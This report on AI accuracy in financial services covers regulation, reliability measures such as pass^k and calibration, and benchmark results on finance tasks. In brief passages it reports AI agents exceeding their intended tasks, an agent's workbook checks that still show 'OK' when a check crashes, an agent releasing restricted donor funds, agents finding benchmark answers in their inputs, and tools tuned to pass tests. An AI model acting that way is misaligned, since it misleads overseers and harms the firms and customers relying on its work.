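Many statements to customers fall under rules with no tolerance for error. Under a federal rule called Regulation B, a US lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the specific main reasons. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough, and the official commentary requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. This creates a risk with language models, which can write a plausible explanation for almost any decision. Suppose a scoring system rejects someone because of high card balances, and a language model drafts a letter that cites a short employment history. The letter is wrong even if the applicant has changed jobs recently. Regulation B excuses a clerical or electronic error only if the lender can show that the error was unintentional and that the lender had reasonable procedures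 to prevent such errors.

In July 2025, the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle allegations by the attorney general of Massachusetts about its automated lending decisions. One allegation was that Earnest gave rejected applicants inaccurate reasons in its notices. The case concerned scoring models and rules, not a chatbot.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly from British Columbia to Toronto after a grandmother's death. According to the chatbot on Air Canada's website, a passenger could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days after the ticket was issued. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction afterwards. Air Canada refused because its actual policy, which the chatbot's answer had linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

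Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), it found that the company was responsible for everything on its website, that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

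The decision does not bind other courts, and the sum was small, but the tribunal applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation. That law would apply in much the same way to a bank whose chatbot misstated an early-repayment charge. It requires reasonable care, so one wrong answer does not automatically make a firm liable. The firm would have to show what it did to prevent wrong answers, and a link to the correct terms may not be enough. The possible losses are larger in finance, where a customer may choose a mortgage or cash in a pension based on a chatbot's answer. The US consumer finance regulator warned in *Chatbots in Consumer Finance* (2023) that wrong answers from a bank's chatbot could break federal consumer law.

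Regulators have also taken action against financial firms over what they said about their own AI. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about how they used AI. A firm that advertises its tool as 99% accurate should be able to show where that number comes from.

FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, requires firms to keep their communications fair, balanced and free of misleading claims. Covington's *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms' use of GenAI* (2025) notes that a chatbot's answers may count as correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, all of which firms must supervise and keep. If an answer counts as a retail communication, meaning one that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, a qualified supervisor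 generally has to approve it before the firm uses it. This is easy to do for a brochure, but for text that a model writes during a conversation, the firm has to rely much more on testing in advance and reviewing samples afterwards.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires firms' communications to be clear, fair and not misleading. Its Consumer Duty also requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm and helping customers understand what they are buying. A chatbot answer that is literally true could therefore still fall short of these requirements if it gives a customer the wrong idea of a product. Grant Thornton's *Embedding Consumer Duty in an AI governance framework* points out that firms remain responsible for customer outcomes when AI is involved.

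### Rules about how a firm builds and supervises its system

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that sets an accuracy requirement specifically for AI. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, without giving a number, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider, usually the company that builds the system, must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how it measured this. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system will therefore get an accuracy figure, but the provider chooses the measure, and the bank must still check whether the figure holds for its own applicants.

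The Act lists two financial uses as high-risk. One is assessing individuals' creditworthiness or giving them a credit score, with an exception for systems that detect fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Lending to companies, motor insurance and processing supplier invoices are not on the list, so Article 15 would not apply to the invoice tool.

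The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards meant to define "appropriate" more precisely were late. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review that month, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, including credit and insurance, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys and lifts.

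FINRA has written no separate rules for AI. Its existing rules are meant to be technology neutral and continue to apply when firms use generative AI, according to FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*. One of them requires firms to supervise their staff and business. A firm that uses generative AI for this supervision must have procedures that consider the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*. FINRA first discussed the risks of AI agents in its annual oversight report of December 2025. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) summarises that discussion and FINRA's expectations for testing and monitoring.

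The next report, published on December 7, 2026, is more specific about agents. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) says that a quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA is concerned that agents can go beyond their intended task and build further errors on a hallucination, and that it may be hard to reconstruct afterwards what they did. It suggests that firms give agents narrow access to systems, log their activity in detail and make clear who can shut them down. It also suggests keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems. These practices are not required, but a brokerage firm that lets an agent release payments would be going against the last one, however low the agent's error rate.

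The FCA also relies on its existing rules. In October 2026, after a parliamentary committee had asked for practical guidance by the end of the year, it published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and from tests with firms. The publication concentrates on three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, meaning a firm's ability to keep its services running, according to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins reproduced in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The FCA sees a risk that firms will depend too heavily on their AI suppliers, as O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*. A month later it set out its expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), addressed to technology providers and social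 media platforms as well as financial firms. These expectations include transparent communication with customers, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (2026).

Much of the thinking behind this approach is in *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the FCA commissioned from Sheldon Mills, one of its former executives. Mills describes how the human role changes as firms delegate more to AI. At first a person uses AI as a tool, and later works alongside it or makes decisions based on its recommendations. The person then only approves actions that the AI has prepared, and finally just monitors the results while it acts within agreed limits. Mills argues that accuracy is the main concern in the early stages, and that consent, accountability and redress become harder problems later. Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, named executives answer for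 particular parts of a firm. Mills found that this still applies to AI, but that firms and regulators will have to work out how it operates as systems become more autonomous. Banks also have guidance on managing model risk, which mostly concerns validation and record-keeping.

### Whether regulators should set accuracy thresholds for AI

Some people who apply these rules would like more definite limits. A-Team Insight, a financial technology trade publication, reports on an exercise that raised the question of which metrics would show that a model's outputs meet regulators' expectations, and argues that compliance teams need clearly defined thresholds. According to LawFuel, firms welcomed the FCA's decision not to write AI-specific rules, but found it hard to tell how the existing ones apply in new situations. Some customers want evidence too. In a survey for the Mills Review, summarised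 in A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, 30% of consumers said proof of accuracy and reliability would lead them to use AI in their finances, and 32% said the same of protection if something goes wrong.

There is also an economic argument for a legal maximum error rate. When lenders calculate their own costs, they leave out the harm to reliable borrowers they refuse. A legal maximum would protect those borrowers and stop careful lenders from losing business to rivals that save money on checking.

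Most of the industry seems to oppose detailed rules, at least in Britain. QA Financial's *BoE sharpens focus on AI governance and testing in financial services* reports that many participants in discussions involving the Bank of England saw no need yet for prescriptive rules on AI and preferred regulators to share examples of good practice. The firms and others who responded to the Mills review did not ask for a new system either, and the review concluded that the FCA should not rush to write rules. BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* says UK regulators have resisted calls for an AI rulebook. Regulated firms can be expected to prefer fewer rules, but the objections to a single error limit hold regardless of who makes them. An error rate that is harmless in meeting notes would be ruinous in wire transfers, and models change faster than regulations. A threshold can also become a target.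 The SEC staff worried about companies that misstate their earnings by just under the 5% threshold, and a supplier could similarly tune a tool to pass an official test without making it more reliable at anything else.

Even detailed standards tend not to set numerical error limits. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, has written a reliability principle for AI financial products that covers rounding, currency conversion and compound interest, and requires consistent answers to similar questions. Consumer Reports says a product should not invent financial figures, which is in effect a limit of zero, but it gives no acceptable error rate for anything. No generative tool can be guaranteed to meet that limit, so a firm that adopted this standard would still have to decide how many failures would justify withdrawing the product.

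The existing tolerances suggest that a numerical limit could work where errors can be clearly identified and counted. The APR has a prescribed formula, so anyone with the loan terms can calculate the correct figure, and banks routinely count returned debits. A regulator could set a similar limit for a tool that reads due dates from invoices or copies income figures from payslips. Setting one for a chatbot that explains pensions would be much harder, because experts might disagree about whether an answer was misleading, and the measured error rate would depend heavily on which questions the test included.

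Delegating decisions to AI may weaken the case for relying only on general principles. In *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, Slaughter and May asks what happens to the present framework when a human is no longer in the loop. When a person approves each decision, a regulator can ask whether that person took proper care. Once an AI agent makes thousands of decisions that nobody reads, its error rate is the most direct evidence of care. The FCA is now collecting its own evidence through live tests of AI at firms including Barclays, UBS and Lloyds. It plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, according to QA Financial's *Barclays, UBS and Lloyds join FCA’s live AI testing push in UK*.

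## Measures that a single accuracy figure leaves out

An accuracy figure is an average over many tasks, usually from one attempt at each. Two tools with the same average can fail in different ways, and a firm may be able to tolerate one tool's failures but not the other's. A buyer can ask for other measures that distinguish them, most of which need only repeated runs and simple arithmetic.

### Success on every attempt

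Suppose two tools each pass half the tasks in a test. The first passes the same half every time, and the second has a 50% chance of passing each task on any attempt. To tell them apart, a tester has to run each tool on the same tasks repeatedly. The chance that k attempts at a task all succeed is pass^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is pass@k. If a tool passes a task with probability p and the attempts are independent, pass^k is p^k and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The tester then averages each measure over all the tasks.

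| Tool | Accuracy | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes half the tasks every time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Passes every task half the time | 50% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

A high pass@k is useful when someone can easily pick out the good attempt, as when choosing the best of eight slogans, but it is of little use for payments, where nobody knows which attempt was right.

Two invoice tools can make the same number of errors on average when a firm processes each invoice once, but need different remedies. Suppose one tool has an error rate of 2%, and all its errors come from one supplier's layout. Running every invoice twice would reveal nothing, because the tool would make the same mistakes both times, but the firm could send that supplier's invoices to a clerk. If the other tool has an independent 2% chance of getting each invoice wrong on each run, the firm couldn't single out a supplier, but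 comparing two runs would expose nearly all the errors. Out of 10,000 invoices, exactly one run would be wrong on about 392, and both would be wrong on about four.

Real agents fall between these extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent that used GPT-5 to operate a computer succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%.

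Newer models have the same problem on some kinds of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents multi-stage analytical tasks, three times each. On tasks that required the agent to depart from the direct route, 11 of 13 agents never made all the right decisions in all three attempts, and the best agent did so on only 11% of these tasks. But on tasks where the right decision was to stop, GPT-6 Astra passed all three attempts at any task it passed once.

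Agents also become less consistent when the software they use is faulty. *Claw-Eval* (2026) deliberately made some tool calls fail or run slowly. As the share of disrupted calls rose from zero to 60%, the share of tasks completed in at least one of three attempts (pass@3) hardly changed, but the share completed in all three (pass^3) dropped sharply. Even for Claude Opus 4.6, the most resilient model in the test, the gap between the two measures grew from 9.9 to 20.5 percentage points.

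Testers often estimate pass^k from more than k runs. If c of n runs succeed, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs, so its estimated pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. The paper treats this as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience, but if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8^8, or 17%. The estimate is correct on average over many tasks, but ten runs of a single task are too few to make it reliable.

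### Repeated runs on financial work

A tool's average score can stay stable while its individual answers change. *QuantEval* (2026) ran three models three times each on financial questions, and the standard deviation of each model's average score was under half a percentage point. But a tool that answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would also score close to 50% every time on a long enough test. A buyer should therefore also ask how often individual answers changed between runs.

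Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, tested whether three OpenAI models, all now old, gave consistent outputs when they processed the same financial texts 50 times. When deciding whether a sentence was forward-looking, two of the models gave the same answer in all 50 runs for over 92% of sentences. Consistency was lower on harder tasks, and the length of summaries varied by 8% to 15% on average. In one case, averaging five runs reduced the variation in length from about 8.5% to 3%.

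The models were also more consistent than human experts at judging the tone of financial news. Even on sentences where the experts disagreed, 97% to 98% of a model's runs agreed. This consistency may not be an advantage, because a user who always gets the same answer to a debatable question can't tell from the answers that it is debatable.

Wang and Wang found in simulations that the remaining variation rarely changed the conclusions of a statistical analysis. Alex Kim, however, shows that measures from a single run can produce unstable estimates and false findings of statistical significance. Running the model several times is an easy precaution in either case.

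Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, used a much stricter test, counting two outputs as consistent only if the text was identical. At temperature zero, two small models produced the same text in all 16 runs of each task. One of them was made by IBM, where both researchers work. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, had a consistency of only 12.5%. The researchers conclude that small models are the right choice for regulated financial work, but the evidence for this is weak. Exact matching penalises harmless changes of wording, they tested only one model of GPT-OSS-120B's size, and server software can cause such variation in any model.

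An agent can reach the same decision through different steps. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 invented problems with financial data three times each. It made the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. Such figures depend on the number of runs. If a tool gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs only 43%. Tools can therefore be compared fairly only on the same number of runs.

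*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) repeated the exercise with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and also recorded the inputs to each tool. On average, 94% to 95% of runs gave the most common decision for their case, but only 45% to 52% followed the most common path. Many of the differences were probably harmless. In one case, though, one Claude Sonnet 5 run searched the history of earlier fixes with a different term from the other two runs and found nothing, while the other two found a record of 50 similar cases. All three runs reached the same decision, so comparing only decisions would have missed the difference.

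The same study shows that a tool can be consistent and still often be wrong. Two AI systems judged whether an agent's proposed banking actions complied with written rules, judging every situation three times. The more consistent system gave its most common verdict for a situation 98.7% of the time but was right only 54.5% of the time. The other was less consistent, at 93.1%, but was right 82.6% of the time.

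### Errors over many steps

An agent that prepares a payment may have to find the invoice, match it to an order, look up the supplier and enter the amount, and one mistake can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability s and the steps are independent, all n steps succeed with probability s^n. At 99% per step, all 50 steps of a 50-step run succeed only about 60% of the time. For 90% of 50-step runs to finish without an error, each step would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

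Steps are rarely independent, so multiplying their accuracy rates can give the wrong success rate for a whole run. Suppose an agent opens the wrong file in 1% of its runs and gets all 50 steps wrong, but makes no mistakes in its other runs. Each step is right 99% of the time, and 99% of runs succeed, but multiplying would predict only about 60%. Multiplying can also overestimate the success rate if each step was tested separately with clean inputs, because in real work later steps build on the results of earlier ones.

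An agent that corrects its own errors is much more likely to complete a long task. If each step succeeds with probability s, and the agent notices and corrects a share r of its errors before they do harm, the effective success rate per step is 1 − (1 − s)(1 − r). When s is 99% and r is 80%, the effective rate is 99.8%, and the chance of getting through 50 steps rises from 60% to 90%. This works only for errors that the agent can still undo, so checks are most valuable just before a payment is sent.

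METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how their success rates fall as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed with a given probability. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. If every minute of work carried the same independent risk of failure, the 80% horizon would be about 44 minutes. The actual horizon is shorter because tasks also differ in difficulty, and the model fails some short ones.

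Most financial uses need far more than 80% success. Extending the curve through GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute, but this estimate is very rough. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

Horizons have since grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR then had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. It also reports that the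 update found some abilities still growing exponentially, but models weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the estimates of human working time could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. Most of METR's tasks involve software and have clear criteria for success, so a 12-hour horizon on them doesn't mean that a model can do 12 hours of bookkeeping.

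### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have assembled the broadest set of measures, twelve in all. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and score each measure from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The examples in the table are invented.

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistency** | | |
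| Outcome | (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed | 4 of 5 runs succeed: 0.36 |
| Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in the mix of action types | Same mix in every run: 1 |
| Order of actions | 1 minus the share of actions to change to turn one run into another | 2 of 4 actions differ: 0.5 |
| Resources | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost or time divided by its mean | Deviation is half the mean: 0.61 |
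| **Robustness** | | |
| Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy (at most 1) | 72% against 80%: 0.9 |
| Environment | The same, with changed data formats or tool interfaces | 76% against 80%: 0.95 |
| Wording | The same, with reworded requests | 64% against 80%: 0.8 |
| **Predictability** | | |
| Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate | 90% confident, right 75% of the time: 0.85 |
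| Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence | 3 of 4 pairs: 0.75 (chance is 0.5) |
| Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)², where a success is 1 and a failure 0 | 90% confident and wrong: 0.19 |
| **Safety** | | |
| Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule | 97 of 100: 0.97 |
| Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) | One low and one high: 0.38 |

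Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent handles an airline's customers and can issue refunds and change bookings. The researchers used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the setting was available. In further runs, the researchers reworded the requests, changed data formats and made tools fail, and they asked the agents to rate their confidence after finishing.

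Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and the newest broke far fewer rules. Consistency barely improved. Discrimination did not improve on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at telling their successes from their failures. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although accuracy rose on both. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, which is a serious concern for anyone who plans to let an agent handle money.

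The team publishes its results online in Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which in late November 2026 still covered the same 15 models and so had no results for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. One agent in the tracker has an accuracy of only 17% but an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than most of the others, because it nearly always failed the same tasks. A buyer therefore needs to see accuracy alongside consistency. The scores also depend on the kind of work. GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 63% and a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark, but 80% and 0.84 on the other, according to Princeton HAL's *Agent* page for the model.

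The final results correct two problems in the earlier version. The old formula for outcome consistency gave a task zero unless all five runs agreed. Some agents could also find the GAIA answers in their input files or on the web.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and each model ran in only one harness per benchmark. A language model judged the violations, and it makes mistakes. Another team might reasonably choose other measures or weights. Running agents at temperature zero may also make them look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

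One objection is that these measures will become redundant, since a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that current agents are far from always right, and that until they are, two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. The possible difference shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. If runs are independent, pass^k is at most the accuracy and at least the accuracy to the power k. At 80% accuracy, pass^8 can be anywhere from 17% to 80%, so a buyer needs to measure it. At 99.5%, it is between 96% and 99.5%. The objection is therefore fairly strong for a tool that reads clean invoices almost perfectly, but the firm would still need to know what happens when a supplier changes its invoice layout.

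Another objection is that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is consistent but useless. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest that users leave out or reweight the measures that don't suit their purpose.

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether it assists a person or acts alone. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but it would be unacceptable if it acted alone.

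### Confidence and declining to answer

A tool can hand its doubtful cases to a person only if its confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, a property called discrimination. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. If a tool gives 90% confidence on every invoice and is right 90% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which invoices it got wrong. A tool that gives 60% confidence whenever it is right and 50% whenever it is wrong is badly calibrated, but a cut-off at 55% would catch every error. The most accurate agent on the Princeton HAL dashboard was right 80% of the time and had a calibration score of 0.80, but its discrimination score was only 0.54, little better than chance.

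A business can set a confidence threshold and use only the answers that meet it. Coverage is the share of all items that get such an answer, and the relevant error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers the error rate if the tool's confidence is good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose the invoice tool processes 10,000 invoices a month and gets 2% of them (200) wrong, and its confidence scores are reasonably good.

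| Tool's confidence | Invoices | Wrong | Error rate | Cheapest treatment | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 7,000 | 14 | 0.2% | Release unchecked | $6,300 |
| 95% to 99% | 2,000 | 46 | 2.3% | Have a person check | $7,880 |
| Below 95% | 1,000 | 140 | 14% | Give to a clerk | $8,100 |

The total is $22,280, compared with $37,000 if a person checks every invoice. About 28 errors get through instead of 40, including the clerk's own. But if the confidence scores were unrelated to the errors, the 7,000 unchecked invoices would contain about 140 errors instead of 14.

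A threshold of 95% would give a coverage of 90% and an error rate of 0.67%, close to the 0.625% at which checking becomes worth its cost. But that average combines the much more accurate invoices above 99% with those between 95% and 99%, which have an error rate of 2.3% and should not be released unchecked. The firm should look at the error rate in each confidence band as well as the average for everything above the threshold.

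In 1998, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues described a neural network system that read the amounts on cheques and left the doubtful ones to human operators. Such a system became worthwhile for the bank once it could read 50% of cheques correctly, reject 49% and get 1% wrong. The bank could accept that many rejections because it already had people to read those cheques.

That 1% is a share of all cheques. Of the cheques the machine accepted, about 2% (1 in 51) were wrong, and this is the figure to compare with an error tolerance for unchecked work. A supplier can make a tool look better by its choice of denominator. In the banking tests in Khatchadourian's *DFAH-Bench*, one AI judge gave a valid decision in 98% of its answers but on only 70% of the actions it was supposed to judge, mostly because the input was too long to send. A buyer should ask for coverage as a share of everything the tool was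 given, including the cases that never reached the model.

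## How current models score on financial work

Researchers and companies have tested AI models on questions about money, on spreadsheets and accounts that take people hours to prepare, and on payments in simulated banks. The possible harm rises in that order. Nearly all the results below date from 2026, though several are for models that have since been replaced.

### Answering questions

*Artificial Authority* (2026), by the British technology firm Saturn, tested 18 models on 121 questions about pensions, tax, debt and savings. Each model answered every question five times. An answer counted as right only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. One of the models has since been retired, and the other 17 gave wrong or incomplete answers 57% of the time, as Randall reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026).

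| Group | Wrong or incomplete answers |
|---|---|
| All 17 models | 57% |
| Free models | 63% |
| Paid models | 49% |
| Easiest questions, with no calculation | 46% |
| Hard questions, with several interacting tax rules | 88% |
| Best model (Claude Opus 5), all questions | 39% |
| Best model, hard questions | 67% |

Some models failed on 99% of the hard questions, according to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026).

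Omissions caused at least 55% of the failures, which comes to about 32% of all answers. Invented rules caused 6.1% of failures, or roughly one answer in 29. 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times's coverage, reports two serious errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 misexplained a pension rule in a way that could have cost the user £17,500 in tax, and in another test a model wrongly claimed that student borrowers could stop repaying once they moved abroad.

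Saturn sells AI software to more than 750 financial advice firms, so it stands to gain if people distrust general chatbots, and its marking was strict. But other tests also found problems. Which?, a British consumer organisation, found repeated factual errors in every AI tool it tested, including a wrong allowance for ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts. The tools also often overlooked differences in the rules between parts of the UK. NextLadder Ventures' *Leading AI Models Still Missing Critical Details When Giving Financial Advice* (2026) announces a similar finding from a test with Vals AI, a company that evaluates models.

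Financial analysts ask narrower questions, which company filings can usually answer. In 2023 the testing company Patronus AI released FinanceBench, a set of questions about the reports that US listed companies file with the SEC. It is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how bad models used to be at this work. Fortune (2023) reported that when Meta's Llama 2 had to find the answers in a database of these filings, it got 19% right and 70% wrong, and didn't answer the rest.

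Vals AI designed a more demanding successor, Finance Agent, around the work of junior analysts. The agent can search filings and the web, look up share prices and use a calculator. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, from June 2026, describes 927 questions, and the published scores come from the 450 that remain private. Each question has several weighted checks, and an answer that fails a "dealbreaker" check gets no credit. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest at the time, with 57.9%. Scores passed 70% for summarising filings and analysing earnings, but no AI model scored above 23% on building financial models or on comparing the prices paid in past takeovers.

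Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on the current version (2.1) of Vals AI's *Finance Agent* benchmark in November 2026 with 69.5%, ahead of Gemini 4 Neon with 68.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 67.8%. These scores are too close to justify choosing one model over another.

Scores from different versions of the same test are also hard to compare. The best score on Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* was 64.4% in May 2026. A month later, the best score on version 2 was more than six points lower because Vals AI had written harder questions and marked numbers more strictly.

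Models have been similarly accurate on long contracts. Vals AI's *CorpFin* tested whether models understood credit agreements, and Claude Opus 5 led it in August 2026 with 73.2%. Vals AI no longer runs new models on this test because it considers the scores saturated. They may have levelled off near 73% because the remaining questions are very hard, or because some of the official answers are debatable.

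### Producing spreadsheets, accounts and client documents

A financial spreadsheet must be correct, and other people must be able to follow and change it. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on both. Its benchmark, MBABench-2.0, appeared in October 2026 and has 101 tasks. In each task, an agent receives data and instructions and builds a complete spreadsheet, for example to value a company or plan its debt repayments. The researchers estimate that the longest task would take an experienced person 33 hours. They tested about 20 combinations of model and harness, and each combination attempted each task once.

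An agent passed a task only if its workbook had the correct answer to every question and broke only a few of 128 other rules, such as stating units and keeping assumptions in one place. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex, passed 16% of the tasks, and many agents passed none. Agents did much better when judged on the numbers alone. The top agents solved most of the easy tasks, and the best scores were 59% on tasks of medium difficulty or above and 45% on the hardest group.

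One task required a daily forecast of a company's accounts over 3,653 days, followed by answers to 130 questions. No single step is difficult. If a cost averages $100 a day but arises only on weekdays, the spreadsheet should show $140 on each weekday, which is $700 a week divided by five. An agent that enters $100 will understate the cost by $200 a week, and the error will carry through to the company's value. Only Claude Fable 5.1, working in Anthropic's Cowork, answered all 130 questions correctly. Its workbook still failed because it had hard-coded the dates and the ten-year period, and the calculations broke when someone changed key inputs substantially. On one question, seven other agents gave an account's balance, 933.6 million, instead of the amount of cash that had moved, 26.4 million.

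Poeltl and colleagues looked for the cause of every numerical failure.

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paid a full month's salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgement | 28% | Repaid debt only from cash while a credit line stood unused |
| Technical failure | 15% | Left every answer cell blank |
| Faulty construction | 11% | Included 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
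| No check for plausibility | 2% | Let the share of customers using a product grow past 100% |

For the Claude and GPT agents, the first two causes accounted for 85% of failures. Their spreadsheets were usually well built but often the wrong ones for the task. A calculator would not prevent this mistake, and a reviewer who checks only the formulas may miss it.

The agents' own checks were often unreliable too. In one workbook by Grok 4.6, a cell showed "OK" unless a check displayed "FAIL", so it still showed "OK" when a check crashed and displayed an error code. Poeltl and colleagues found dozens of workbooks with this kind of fault.

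OpenAI and Anthropic helped fund this research. Its results are unflattering to both companies' products, so the funding is little reason to doubt the findings.

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on month-end bookkeeping. The data company Mercor built the benchmark with Ramp, which sells financial software, and released it in July 2026. Its 160 tasks are set in ten invented companies, each with an accounting system, spreadsheets and other files. The agents reconcile accounts, post invoices, explain differences from the budget and calculate expenses that are due but unpaid. Accounting experts wrote the tasks and the yes-or-no criteria for marking them, with an average of about 14 criteria per task.

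Nine models attempted each of the 160 tasks eight times. Claude Fable 5 had the highest average, meeting 56.4% of the criteria, but complete solutions were rare. Muse Spark 1.1, from Meta, fully solved the most tasks at least once in eight attempts (21.5%), and GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved the most in all eight (2.6%). On 93 tasks, no model produced a complete solution in any attempt.

The three best models rarely had trouble finding files or using software. Most of their failures in a sample of 74 came from faulty reasoning about the information they had found. Claude Fable 5, for example, treated a report by a charity's programme director as the donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted.

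An account can also reconcile and still be wrong. A law firm had recorded $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as its own expense instead of as an advance to a client. Muse Spark 1.1 compared the account for client advances with the ledger behind it, found zero in both, and concluded that they agreed. They agreed only because the fees were missing from both. The model hadn't opened the document that authorised the firm to recover these costs.

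Investment banks set a different standard, which is whether a document could go to a client. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 100 tasks based on the experience of 502 current and former bankers. A typical task takes a banker five hours and may require a spreadsheet, a slide deck and a memo that agree with one another. GPT-5.4 did best of the nine models tested, but it failed nearly half the criteria, and bankers rated none of its work as ready for a client. Those results are from April 2026 and GPT-5.4 is now several versions old, so newer models may produce some work that is ready for a client.

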